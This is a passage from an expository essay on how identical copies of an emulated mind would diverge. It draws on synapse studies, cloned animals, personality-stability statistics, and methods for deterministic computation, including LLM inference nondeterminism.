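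Neither the double-pass tests nor the gambles include this feedback. The experimenters fix the list of questions in advance, so a different answer to the third question does not change the fourth. Agranov and Ortoleva's computer played out each chosen gamble but did not show the result until the end, so a win or loss could not affect a student's later choices. The agreement rates from these experiments therefore apply only while copies still face the same situations.

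How long this lasts depends on how often a difference has consequences. Suppose, for illustration, that copies make one choice a minute, differ on one in a hundred, and that one in ten of those differences changes what happens next. Each choice would then have a one in a thousand chance of separating their situations, and they would have a 50% chance of separating within about 700 choices, or nearly 12 hours. Many of Hanson's short-lived copies would have finished their task by then. Copies whose work involves many close decisions, such as negotiation, could separate within minutes.

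Circumstances can also make the copies' behavior converge again. If the client is determined to hire this translator, a second phone call may persuade the hesitant copy, and both will spend the night on the same contract. Their memories of the day will differ slightly, but most of what they do next will be the same. Routine work, fixed schedules and strict supervisors would all have this effect.

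To prevent the feedback, an operator would have to give the copies surroundings that do not respond to them. Two copies can watch the same film whatever they think of it, but they can't keep having the same conversation once one of them says something different. If the operator recorded the client's side of the call with one copy and played it to the other, the second copy would soon hear replies to things it had not said.

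## Change over days to years: synapses, cloned animals and personality

Two copies that have had different conversations will remember different things, but they may still have the same temperament, skills and weaknesses. Their dispositions will diverge only if their brains store the differences in a lasting form. The closest evidence on how this would happen comes from pairs of synapses that received the same signals, genetically identical animals raised alike, and people who answered the same personality questionnaire years apart.

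### Two synapses with one history

An axon, the output fibre of a neuron, sometimes forms two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses receive the same spikes, and the receiving neuron's activity affects them similarly. But each transmits or fails by chance, as matching synapses in two copies would if the copies drew separate random numbers. If a synapse's history determines its strength despite this noise, the two should end up equally strong. They should also be about the same size, because larger synapses are usually stronger.

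In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) compared 17 pairs of synapses in electron microscope images of the hippocampus of three adult rats. In each pair, one axon had formed both synapses on the same branch of the receiving neuron. They measured the small bulge on the receiving neuron at each synapse. The largest bulges in the tissue had about 60 times the volume of the smallest, but within a typical pair the standard deviation was only 8.3% of the average volume. Synapses that one axon had formed on different branches were no more alike than random pairs. With such precise control, a synapse could have about 26 distinguishable sizes, enough to store 4.7 bits.

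The close match is surprising, because synapses fail to transmit so many of the spikes that reach them. Bartol and colleagues calculated how long a synapse would have to average over its failures to become this precise. If it transmits each spike with probability p, the number of transmissions after n spikes has an average of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative variation, and setting this to 0.083 gives

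n = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

A synapse that transmits a tenth of its spikes (p = 0.1) needs to average over about 1,306 spikes, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second or 52 seconds at 25 per second. A synapse that transmits half of its spikes needs only about 145. Other sources of noise would make these times longer. Averaging over such periods is plausible because an enzyme involved in changing synapses adds up calcium signals over minutes to hours.

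Averaging over time would help keep two copies alike. Their spike times would start to differ within a fraction of a second, but if both copies spent the next half hour on the same task, each synapse might receive nearly the same number of spikes in both.

Dvorkin and Ziv (2016), in *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes*, found much less agreement between paired synapses. They grew networks of rat cortical neurons on glass and labeled a protein with a glowing tag whose brightness indicates a synapse's size. They photographed the synapses through a microscope every 30 or 60 minutes for two days. If activity history controlled synapse size, two synapses formed by the same axon should have grown and shrunk together.

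They did so only weakly. For synapses from the same axon on the same branch, the size changes had an average correlation of 0.34. For synapses from different axons, the lowest average was 0.06. Dvorkin and Ziv also checked how high the correlation could have been. They varied the brightness of the microscope's laser so that all synapses appeared to change together, and the equipment registered a correlation of only 0.78. They used these three numbers to divide the changes by cause:

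- shared history: (0.34 − 0.06) / 0.78 ≈ 36%
- changes at the individual synapse: (0.78 − 0.34) / 0.78 ≈ 56%

The remaining 8% or so came from changes affecting the whole receiving neuron or branch. A second way of calculating the correlations gave similar results, and Dvorkin and Ziv rounded the shares to 40%, 50% and 10%.

The sizes themselves were not very similar either, with a correlation of 0.23 between paired synapses. Dvorkin and Ziv found the same correlation in 124 pairs from a published reconstruction of mouse cortex. Bartol and colleagues had cited a reconstruction of mouse cortex to support their view, because its paired synapses were more alike than chance would explain. These findings are compatible, since a weak similarity can still be statistically significant.

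Dvorkin and Ziv also dispute how closely the hippocampal pairs matched, calculating that the volumes in those 17 pairs differed by a factor of about two on average. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Bartol and colleagues reported the median, which a few badly matched pairs would hardly affect. The hippocampus may also control its synapses more precisely than the cortex does. The larger samples from the cortex suggest that shared history only partly predicts a synapse's size there.

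### Synapses that change by themselves

The changes that paired synapses do not share seem to be largely spontaneous. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process*, a 2014 paper, explains that synapses change size even without any particular pattern of activity, or any activity at all. In Dvorkin and Ziv's networks, the gap between a synapse's largest and smallest readings over two days averaged 37% of its mean size. When the researchers blocked all spikes with a drug, the gap shrank to about 23%. The 23% is an imperfect measure of spontaneous change, because silencing a network also makes its synapses grow to compensate.

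Similar changes occur in living animals. Dvorkin and Ziv cite measurements showing that cortical synapses changed in size by 44% on average in mice that stayed in their home cages. By comparison, the strong artificial stimulation that researchers use to imitate learning typically enlarges a synapse by 50% or less.

Rubinski and Ziv (2015), in *Remodeling and Tenacity of Inhibitory Synapses*, found that inhibitory synapses behave in much the same way. Individual synapses grew or shrank considerably over several days, while the overall distribution of sizes stayed the same. A random process called a Kesten process describes this pattern well. In its simplest form, a synapse of size s changes according to

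s(t+1) = a·s(t) + b

where a and b take new random values at each step. The factor a averages slightly less than 1, which tends to shrink large synapses, and b keeps small ones from vanishing.

If two copies draw separate values of a and b, the same synapse gradually reaches different sizes in each. The difference eventually levels off because both sizes stay within the usual range. If the copies draw the same values, b cancels out of the difference between the two sizes. That difference is then multiplied by a at each step and would tend to fade. Sharing these random numbers might also be easier than sharing those for synaptic failures. A single stray spike can put the numbers for failures out of step, but a program could draw the numbers for spontaneous growth at fixed times, whatever the neurons were doing.

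An emulation might also leave out spontaneous changes, so its synapses would change only with activity. This would remove one cause of divergence, but the emulation might then learn differently from a real brain. According to Dvorkin and Ziv, some researchers think random changes help a network try out different arrangements of synapses and generalise from what it has learned.

Even large random changes in individual synapses need not alter a skill that depends on many of them. Dvorkin and Ziv cite an estimate that learning a new movement involves about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. If each synapse changes independently and the skill depends on their average strength, that average typically changes about 640 (√410,000) times less than a single synapse does. The calculation does not apply if a few synapses matter much more than the others, or if many of them change together.

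### Representational drift

Over days and weeks, many neurons change which features of a familiar situation they respond to, even though the animal behaves as before. Researchers call this representational drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (2026) describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues in which mice ran through a T-shaped maze that they had already learned to navigate almost perfectly. Neurons in the parietal cortex gradually changed which places in the maze they responded to most. A decoder, a program trained to interpret the neurons' activity on one day, became steadily less accurate on later days.

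*Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) cites evidence that drift within a brain region resembles a rotation. When someone turns a map on a table, every town moves but the distances between towns stay the same. Similarly, the activity patterns for two nearby places in the maze can remain similar to each other even after both have changed.

The brain still has to interpret the changing patterns. Micou and O'Leary (2026) point out in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that the same total drift could come from small changes in every neuron or from sudden jumps in a few. Sudden jumps are easier to correct for, because most neurons still respond as they did the day before, and the brain can use them to work out what the others now represent. Recordings from the parietal and visual cortex did not fit a model in which drift builds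 up from many small, random steps.

Suppose two copies of a mouse ran the same maze every day in separate simulations. A decoder trained on neural activity at the moment of copying would at first work equally well on both. If drift comes from chance changes in synapses, the decoder would later fail on each copy in a different way, although both would still find the reward. The copies would then store the maze differently, though they might still know the same things about it.

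The causes of drift are still uncertain, so it is unclear how much of it copies would share. *Changes in perceptual sampling* attributes part of it to changes in how animals take in a stimulus, which two copies might share if they continued to look at the same things. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* (2026) notes that some neurons keep their preferences for days while others change quickly, and that the rate also depends on how familiar a stimulus is and how often the animal encounters it. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) proposes a mechanism for drift that doesn't require changes in synapses, so a drifting response does not prove that the brain's wiring has changed lastingly.

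The mice's steady performance is limited evidence that they stayed the same, because a test of whether a mouse turns the correct way would not detect a slight increase in caution or curiosity. To find such differences, researchers have to follow individuals over time.

### Identical mice in a shared home

In 2013, Freund and colleagues put forty genetically identical mice into one large, complex enclosure for several months and tracked their movements. According to *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability*, some mice explored far more of the territory than others. The mice that explored more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, and they tended to do less social exploration and play.

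The correlation between exploring and new neurons does not show which came first, but it suggests how a small difference could grow. A slightly bolder mouse visits more places and has more varied experiences, which might change its brain in a way that makes it explore even more. A follow-up study, *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018), proposes this kind of self-reinforcement as a central cause of individuality. It found that a richer environment increased the differences between identical female mice in some traits but not in others.

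Another group built a similar enclosure called Souris City, or "Mouse City". *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* (2018) reports that identical mice living there gradually diverged in where they spent their time and how long they spent alone. In an experiment with 18 mice, the researchers also changed the rules for reaching the water and what the dispensers contained, to see whether individual habits persisted.

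These enclosures resemble a workplace staffed entirely by copies. All the mice had access to the same places and objects, but each had a different set of companions, because that set excluded the mouse itself. Two copies in one office would also have different companions, since each would work alongside the other. If only one of them can lead a meeting, the other has to do something else, and each may become better at the role it happened to get.

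Genetically identical animals can behave differently even when they have the same upbringing. Researchers have bred dozens of strains of mice whose members are practically identical genetically. *Nonshared environment* notes that individuals within a strain still differ widely, even in standardised laboratory conditions. Pups from the same litter differ almost as much as pups from different litters, so the differences come mostly from something littermates don't share.

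### Cloned fish raised alone

Raising each animal separately removes the influence of companions. The Amazon molly, a small, all-female freshwater fish, is well suited to this because each mother gives birth to genetically identical young that need no parental care. Researchers can move the young into separate, identical tanks as soon as they are born.

Bierbach and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, compared fish that had 0, 7 or 28 days of social experience. Consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the total variation in behaviour, even among fish with no social experience. More time with other fish did not increase these differences. Two observations of the same fish therefore have a correlation of about 0.3, and most of the variation was between repeated observations of the same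 fish.

*Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which clonal fish already differed in activity on their first day of life. In the paper's own experiment, clonal fish followed for 280 days showed lasting differences in how they reproduced. Genetically identical fruit flies also develop individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right.

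*The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (Laskowski et al., 2022) suggests that, because the differences appear so early, processes before birth may play a fundamental role in individuality, although behaviour continues to change throughout life. *Born This Way* (2026) recorded the behaviour of 107 Amazon mollies every second for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days, exposing some of them to signs of a predator. The study concluded that individuality begins before birth and that this kind of stress does not disrupt it.

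Cloned animals are a poor substitute for copied minds in one important respect, because they share genes but have never shared a brain state. Chance events affect how each embryo's brain grows, so two clones differ before either has had an experience that a researcher could record. Copies of an adult would share the effects of all such events up to the moment of copying.

The fish experiments therefore suggest that clones differ more than copies would. If much of an animal's individuality is already present at birth and lasts, two copies made later would both have it. The mouse experiments are a reason for caution, because individuals living in the same place became more different from each other over time. But young animals may change more easily than adults, and an emulation would probably be based on an adult brain.

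### How well personality scores predict later scores

Psychologists have followed large numbers of adults for years, usually measuring the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The adults answer the same questionnaire twice, and the researchers calculate the correlation r between the two sets of scores. An r of 1 means everyone has kept the same position relative to the others, while an r of 0 means the earlier scores don't help predict the later ones.

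Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, combined 152 studies. Over 6.7 years, the average correlation between earlier and later trait scores was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 during the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005 with 178,503 participants, also found that personality becomes more stable in early life, but found little further increase after age 25.

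Researchers disagree somewhat about what happens later. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, analysed two representative long-term surveys and found that stability rose until midlife and then declined. The personality of an emulated 30-year-old might therefore change somewhat more than that of an emulated 50-year-old, but both would be much more stable than a child's.

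Some characteristics change faster than others. *Personality Stability and Change* found that maladaptive traits were less stable than adaptive ones, so vulnerability to stress, which affects when a copy might break down, could diverge faster than general temperament. In *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, Breit and colleagues (2024) report that cognitive abilities are highly stable from adolescence to late adulthood, and that general intelligence is the most stable. Two copies of the translator might still be equally quick to learn a language after one had become noticeably more anxious than the other.

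Correlations between earlier and later personality scores fall as the interval gets longer. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* (2023) found an average correlation of 0.68 between students' first and third years and 0.56 between their first and sixth. *Sixteen going on sixty six* (2019) found an average correlation of 0.23 between the scores of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and 50 years later, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* found estimates between −0.16 and 0.26 for six characteristics over 63 years. But teachers rated the participants at age 14, while the participants and people who knew them provided the later ratings, so some of the apparent change may come from the change of raters.

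### From one person's stability to two copies

These studies compare people with their earlier selves, whereas the question about copies is how similar two later selves would be to each other. Suppose an operator copies each of a thousand people, so that there are two versions of each, and tests both versions some years later. Let x be a person's score at the time of copying, on a scale where the group's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The later scores of the two copies are

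y₁ = r·x + e₁
y₂ = r·x + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the changes that the starting score does not predict. If these changes are independent, the copies' later scores have only r·x in common. The correlation between them is then r times r, or r². If each copy's later score has a correlation of 0.7 with the score at copying, the copies have a correlation of 0.49 with each other.

Each copy is less like the other copy than like the original, because both have changed. The average squared difference between two scores is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so with a correlation of 0.49, the copies' scores typically differ by about 1.0 standard deviation. The typical difference is about 0.8 between a copy and its original, and about 1.4 between two unrelated people.

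Applying the same rule to the published correlations gives these estimates:

| Group and interval | Person with later self (r) | Copy with copy (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| College students, 6.7 years | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Adults aged 30, 6.7 years | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Adults aged 50 to 70, 6.7 years | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Medical students, first to sixth year | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Adolescence to 50 years later, corrected for error | 0.31 | 0.10 |

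If personality changed at a constant rate, two copies would be as similar to each other after five years as a person is to their earlier self after ten, because each copy would have had five years to change. *Personality over time* (Replication Index, 2021), a review of early research, discusses Conley's estimate that personality scores have a correlation of 0.98 from one year to the next, after correcting for measurement error. At that rate, the correlation between a person's scores would be about 0.82 over ten years and 0.36 over fifty. Between two copies, it would be about 0.96 after one year, 0.67 after ten and 0.13 after fifty.

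On this estimate, the copies' personalities would take decades to become as unrelated as their voltages became within half a second. But the rate is probably not constant, and r² depends on assumptions that usually make copies look more different than they would be.

### Why copies would probably be more alike than r²

One reason is measurement error. A person who is tired or misreads a question may get a different score without having changed. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) used eight large surveys with short questionnaires. The questionnaires' average reliability for the Big Five traits was only about 0.64 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 means no random error.

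The medical students' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Let q be the reliability of the test, and let A and B be the true stability from the first to the third year and from the third to the sixth. If changes in the earlier period do not help to predict changes in the later one, the three measured correlations should be

- first to third year: q·A = 0.675
- third to sixth year: q·B = 0.692
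- first to sixth year: q·A·B = 0.564

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the last gives q ≈ 0.83. The students' true stability over the whole period was then 0.564 / 0.83, or about 0.68, and copies would have a correlation of 0.46 instead of the 0.31 in the table. Slightly different groups of students took part in each comparison, so these figures are approximate.

Inferring a trait from a few choices produces much more random error than asking people to describe themselves. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 358 measures of people's willingness to take risks, using data from 579,114 respondents. After separating random error from real change, they found that reliability averaged 0.61 when people described their own attitude to risk, but only 0.25 for tasks such as choosing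 between gambles. This fits the frequent reversals on difficult gambles in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. If two copies chose different gambles a year after copying, that would be weak evidence that either had become more cautious.

The r² rule also assumes that copies share only what the starting score reveals, but they would share the entire brain state behind it. According to Replication Index's *Open SOEP* (2019), Anusic and Schimmack estimated that about 70% of the reliable variation in personality comes from lasting traits, and the rest from factors that change over time. If the changeable part had completely turned over since copying, a perfectly reliable test would give a correlation of 0.7 between a person's earlier and later scores, and r² would again be 0.49. But the true correlation between the copies would be 0.7, because both would still have the same lasting traits.

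The lasting part of a trait might be less stable in copies than in ordinary people, who often keep the same jobs, families and friends for years. If these surroundings help keep a trait stable, two copies who moved into different lives could lose some of what the estimate counts as permanent.

Some changes would also happen to both copies. Wright and colleagues combined data from 166,971 people and found that average neuroticism was 0.4 standard deviations lower at age 90 than at 15, while agreeableness and conscientiousness were higher. If an emulation matured in the same way, both copies would become calmer and more conscientious than the original without becoming less like each other. Changes that are the same for everyone don't affect correlations, so a high correlation does not mean that people have stayed the same.

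People also change in individual ways. *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan*, which combined 229 studies with 230,492 participants, found that these individual differences persist throughout life and are largest for neuroticism. Some of them may come from a person's genes or from habits that are already developing at the time of copying. Both copies would inherit those causes and would tend to change in the same direction. If c is the correlation between their unpredicted changes, e₁ and e₂, the copies' later scores have a correlation of

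r² + c(1 − r²)

With r = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this is about 0.75.

For these reasons, r² is better treated as a rough lower guide than as a prediction. The correlation between copies can still fall below r² if c is negative. If one copy of the translator becomes a negotiator while the other withdraws to avoid competing with her, their personalities could move in opposite directions. With c = −0.2, their correlation would fall to about 0.39, even though each might still resemble the original as closely as an ordinary person resembles their earlier self.

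## Computer systems: when identical programs stay identical

All the estimates of how copies drift apart, from spike times to personality scores, assume that something first makes the copies differ. An operator may be able to prevent that. If two computers run the same program from the same saved state, with the same random seed and inputs, the runs should match as long as both computers work correctly, even if the copied mind is chaotic.

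### Why chaos cannot separate identical runs

Two copies that start in exactly the same state stay identical as long as their inputs match, because the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) takes both to the same next state at every step. Chaos does not separate them, since it only amplifies differences that already exist. Random numbers do not separate them either, because a computer's random number generator also follows a fixed rule, and the saved state includes its position in the sequence.

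In a 2006 paper on duplicated brains, Bostrom imagines a program that contains both a mind and the virtual world it lives in, so that nothing enters from outside. Two deterministic computers that start this program from the same conditions will go through the same sequence of states. Bostrom's main question is whether two such runs produce one conscious experience or two. He argues for two, partly because if there were only one, duplicating a brain in severe pain would do no harm.

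### How engineers keep computers in step

Engineers use several methods to make computers repeat each other exactly. Some safety-critical controllers, such as those for car brakes, contain two processors that execute the same instructions. A circuit compares their outputs on every clock cycle, which lasts a few billionths of a second. If the outputs differ, one processor has made an error, and the controller switches to a safe state. Comparing two outputs cannot identify which processor is wrong, but with three processors, the controller can use the output that two of them share.

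Companies that need a service to survive the loss of a machine often run it on several servers. The servers may be far apart, so comparing them on every cycle is impractical. Instead, one server puts all incoming requests into a numbered list, and every server works through the list in that order. The order matters because an account holding $100 ends up with $220 if a $100 deposit comes before 10% interest, but $210 if the interest comes first. When a request depends on the time of day or a random number, the first server looks up the value once and writes it into the list for the others to use.

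An emulation would need a slightly stricter list, giving the exact simulation step at which each sound or image arrives, because a mind keeps changing between inputs. Two copies that heard the same sentence a tenth of a second apart in their own time would receive different inputs.

Two runs of a program can be identical even if they happen at different times. Programmers sometimes study a rare fault by recording everything that enters a program from outside, then running the program again with the recording. The video game Doom stores replays this way. A replay file contains only the player's key presses, and the game recreates everything else by running again. Its random numbers come from a fixed list that starts from the beginning in every game, so the monsters do the same things in the replay. With the same recorded inputs, an operator could run a second copy of a mind a year later, on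 a slower machine, and still get the same thoughts in the same order.

Multiplayer Doom uses the same property to keep several computers in step. Each machine sends the others only its own player's commands, not the positions of all the monsters and bullets. It waits until it has everyone's commands for the current step, then calculates the next state of the whole game. A slow connection delays the game without changing it, because the game advances by steps rather than by real time.

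### Sums that depend on their order

A program can break lockstep without any hardware fault, through the way it adds numbers. Computers usually store fractions in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but the computer can only store 1,250. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of addition. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives

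(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change a number as large as 10^20, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

The errors are usually far smaller. The AI company summed the numbers 1, 0.01, 0.00001 and 10^-10 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the company got 102 different totals, all within about 8 × 10^-17 of zero. Such an error is harmless for most purposes, but it could grow large within a second in a chaotic emulation.

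An emulation would add up thousands of synaptic inputs for every neuron. If it divided this work among many processors and added each partial sum as soon as it arrived, the order of addition would depend on which processor finished first, and two runs could round differently. A programmer can avoid this by waiting for all the partial sums and always adding them in the same order. A programmer can also store the inputs as whole numbers of some very small unit, since whole numbers give the same total in any order.

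### Clocks, faults and hardware

Differences in timing can also make copies diverge. Suppose a camera sends each copy of an emulation 60 images per real second. If one machine pauses to reread a faulty memory chip, its copy sees the next image at an earlier point in simulated time than the other copy does. Messages between processors can also arrive in a different order on each run. The usual remedy is to assign every image and message to a simulation step and make the program wait for any that arrive late.

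Memory faults change the state directly. Server memory normally stores extra bits to correct any single flipped bit in a word, but a fault that flips several bits at once may go uncorrected. An operator could catch such faults by regularly comparing short fingerprints of each machine's complete state. If the fingerprints differ, the operator can reload both copies from the last saved state at which they matched.

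The same program can also give different results on different hardware. One processor may multiply two numbers, round the product, then add a third number and round again. Another may round only once, after the addition. Neither result is a fault, so error correction does not help. Two copies are therefore most likely to stay identical if they run on identical machines with identical software, or if their program specifies every rounding.

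It is practically impossible for two copies to stay identical on analogue chips, which represent a neuron's voltage with a real voltage in a circuit. No two circuits are quite alike, heat makes every voltage fluctuate, and an operator can measure the state only approximately before loading it onto another chip, so the copies always start slightly different. Sandberg and Bostrom do not think an emulation would need analogue hardware, because a digital one can have rounding errors smaller than the brain's own noise. They put the background noise in recordings of the electric fields around neurons at tens of microvolts. If a program uses 16 bits to store voltages over a range of 100 millivolts, neighbouring values are about 1.5 microvolts apart.

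### Brain simulations that repeat exactly

Some neuroscience software is built to reproduce its results exactly. The review *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* describes this as a design goal of NEST, a simulator for large networks of simple neurons. The same network must give the same results no matter how many machines run it.

According to NEST's documentation, the user chooses a single seed, and the program derives all its random numbers from it. NEST divides the neurons among a fixed number of "virtual processes", each with its own stream of random numbers. Whether an operator runs four virtual processes on one computer or spreads them over four, each neuron gets the same numbers in the same order. Some tasks require all the processes to draw from a shared sequence, and NEST regularly checks that they are all at the same point in it.

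If the user changes the number of virtual processes in NEST, the neurons receive different random numbers and the run changes, even with the same seed. The results can also differ in detail when another compiler builds NEST, because compilers come with different methods for turning raw random numbers into numbers that follow, say, a bell curve.

A simulation can repeat exactly even when it includes learning. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* describes tests of the neural simulator NEST on two supercomputers, using a network whose excitatory synapses changed with activity. Each neuron had 11,250 inputs, and a rerun drew the same random numbers for the wiring and the external spikes. Two copies of a mind running in lockstep would likewise form the same memories, so their dispositions would not diverge either.

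Matching two different programs is much harder. In *Reproducing Polychronization* (2018), Pauli, Weidel and colleagues used the NEST simulator to rebuild a network of 1,000 neurons whose code Izhikevich had published. Their first attempt did not reproduce his results. They eventually matched individual spikes and synaptic strengths, but only by exporting the wiring, the neurons' starting state and the stimulation from the original program.

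The network's behaviour depended heavily on technical choices such as the length of the time step and the way the program generated background noise. Published descriptions of networks often omit such details. For example, a description may omit whether the program should strengthen or weaken a synapse first when the synapse receives a spike at the same instant as its target neuron fires. Two copies of a mind could therefore diverge as soon as an operator moved one to a new version of the emulator, even if the new version was just as accurate.

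### One prompt, eighty answers

Identical runs of a language model can easily diverge when nobody has designed the system to prevent it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally choosing at random among the likely candidates. If an operator turns off this random sampling, the model always takes the most probable token, and the same prompt should then always produce the same answer.

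Thinking Machines Lab turned off random sampling in Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, and gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, letting it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The numbers inside the model had probably begun to differ earlier. But when the model always takes the most probable token, a tiny numerical difference changes the text only if two candidates are almost equally probable. Similarly, when people chose repeatedly between gambles, they mostly reversed their choices when the options were almost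 equally attractive. Once one token differs, it becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so the answers can diverge further, much as the two translators' phone calls did.

The researchers traced the differences to the number of other requests the server was handling. A server processes requests in batches, and for speed, its software splits up sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the rounding and occasionally the most probable token. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in a varying order. The researchers ruled this out by multiplying the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. Every result was identical to the last bit.

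The server was deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would have produced the same answers. But each user controlled only one request, so the other users' requests were, in effect, an unintended part of the input I. Copies of a mind that shared a data centre with other programs could receive the same kind of hidden input.

To fix the problem, the researchers rewrote the three operations in which the model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of addition would not depend on the batch. In one of these operations, the usual software might split a list of 1,000 entries into four blocks of 250 one time and into a different number of blocks another time. The new version always uses blocks of 256, with a shorter one at the end, so the boundaries stay in the same places. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

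The fix made the system slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software.

### Cheaper determinism in 2026

Other engineers soon adopted the method and made it faster. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes adding it to SGLang, a program for running language models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. Two separate training runs then produced identical learning curves. In April 2026, the technical report *DeepSeek V4* described software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in both training and use.

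Determinism still slowed busy servers. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that required it could force a whole batch through slower code and cut the server's output by 56%. This may be why, in early 2026, engineers still used deterministic operation mainly for debugging and verification. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had described a faster method, which keeps the fast standard software and pads the batches so the software always splits its sums the same way. The answers were as repeatable as with the earlier fix, and the server produced 15% to 324% more text.

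*Vosti* (2026) points out that a mistake in the scheduler or in the memory that stores earlier results can change an answer even if every sum is repeatable, because they decide what the arithmetic receives. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the GPUs could also alter a model's responses. Models that reason at length were especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference near the beginning could lead to a different chain of reasoning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses one of these cases, in which operators split the same model over different numbers of GPUs.

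An emulated brain would be a different kind of program from a language model, but it would also run on many processors and add up long lists of numbers. Experience with language models suggests that its copies would diverge by default, and that engineers could prevent this with some loss of speed.

### The argument over identical uploads

In the LessWrong forum thread *are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life*, one commenter thought it would be extremely hard to keep two uploads (emulations of a person) identical. Another replied that programmers already keep copies of other software identical.

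The sceptic accepted that it would be easy to give the copies the same starting state and to build two isolated virtual worlds, although two worlds would need twice the computing. Matching the random numbers would be harder if many computers shared the work. The most serious problem was timing. A lost network packet or a memory error that forced a reread would delay one run slightly, which could change the result in a program with many parallel parts. The only reliable solution the sceptic knew was to give up parallel processing and the use of clocks. The operator would also have to replace faulty hardware without disturbing the run, upgrade both copies at exactly the same point, and keep out administrators and hackers. The larger the system and the longer it ran, the more likely it was that a tiny difference would arise and grow.

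The other commenter answered that a well-designed simulation counts its own steps, so delays in real time cannot affect it. StarCraft, another multiplayer game, keeps distant computers synchronised in this way. If part of the calculation fails, the operator can correct the error, rerun that part or, at worst, pause both simulations until the problem is fixed. The copies would not need an isolated virtual world, because the operator could record signals from one set of sensors and send them to both.

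The reply answers the main technical objection, since a parallel program can give the same result every time if its designers fix the order of its sums and messages. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from highly parallel chips. But the sceptic was right that every safeguard has to keep working throughout the run. If, for example, the safeguards failed on one day in a thousand, the chance that two copies were still identical after n days would be 0.999^n, which falls to one half after 693 days, or just under two years. An operator who compared the copies' fingerprints regularly could notice the failure and restore the match.

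Another commenter asked whether overwriting one copied mind to match the other would count as a death, a problem that video games do not have. If the operator compared the copies every second, the overwritten copy would lose at most about a second of experience that the other had not shared, but it could lose a month of experience if nobody compared them for that long.

The sceptic also doubted that anyone would want identical copies, except as insurance against the destruction of one machine. To stay identical, both copies would have to give up much of their freedom to act. The sceptic would want an upload to be able to affect the real world, partly to protect the hardware it depended on. If both copies acted on the world separately, they would get different results and stop being identical.

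### Noise as a design choice

Some critics of emulation have argued that a deterministic computer cannot reproduce the random events in real brains. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a program can include noise. They accept that chance may matter in the brain. Some processes at a synapse involve so few molecules that a single random encounter can change the outcome, and moderate noise can help a sensory system detect a faint signal. But they see no sign that an emulation would need true randomness, and they consider it very unlikely. Pseudorandom numbers, which a program calculates by a fixed rule, should work equally well if the sequence is long enough before it repeats. If they did not, an operator could attach a device that takes random numbers from quantum events.

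Long enough sequences are easy to produce. NEST's developers estimate that in a simulation the size of a human brain, each stream would supply at most about 10^11 random numbers in 100 seconds of simulated time. At that rate, a generator that repeats after 2^256 (about 10^77) numbers would last for about 10^68 simulated seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10^18 seconds.

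If the noise is pseudorandom, the operator can keep two copies identical by giving them the same seed. Quantum noise would make them diverge unless the operator recorded the numbers from one device and supplied them to both.

The program could also make shared noise more robust. In the rat circuit, one stray spike was enough to put a synapse's random numbers out of step with its counterpart's. If the program instead calculated each number from the synapse's identity and the current time step, both synapses would still get the same numbers at the same moments after a stray spike. Chaos would still spread the spike's effects, but the noise would no longer add differences of its own.

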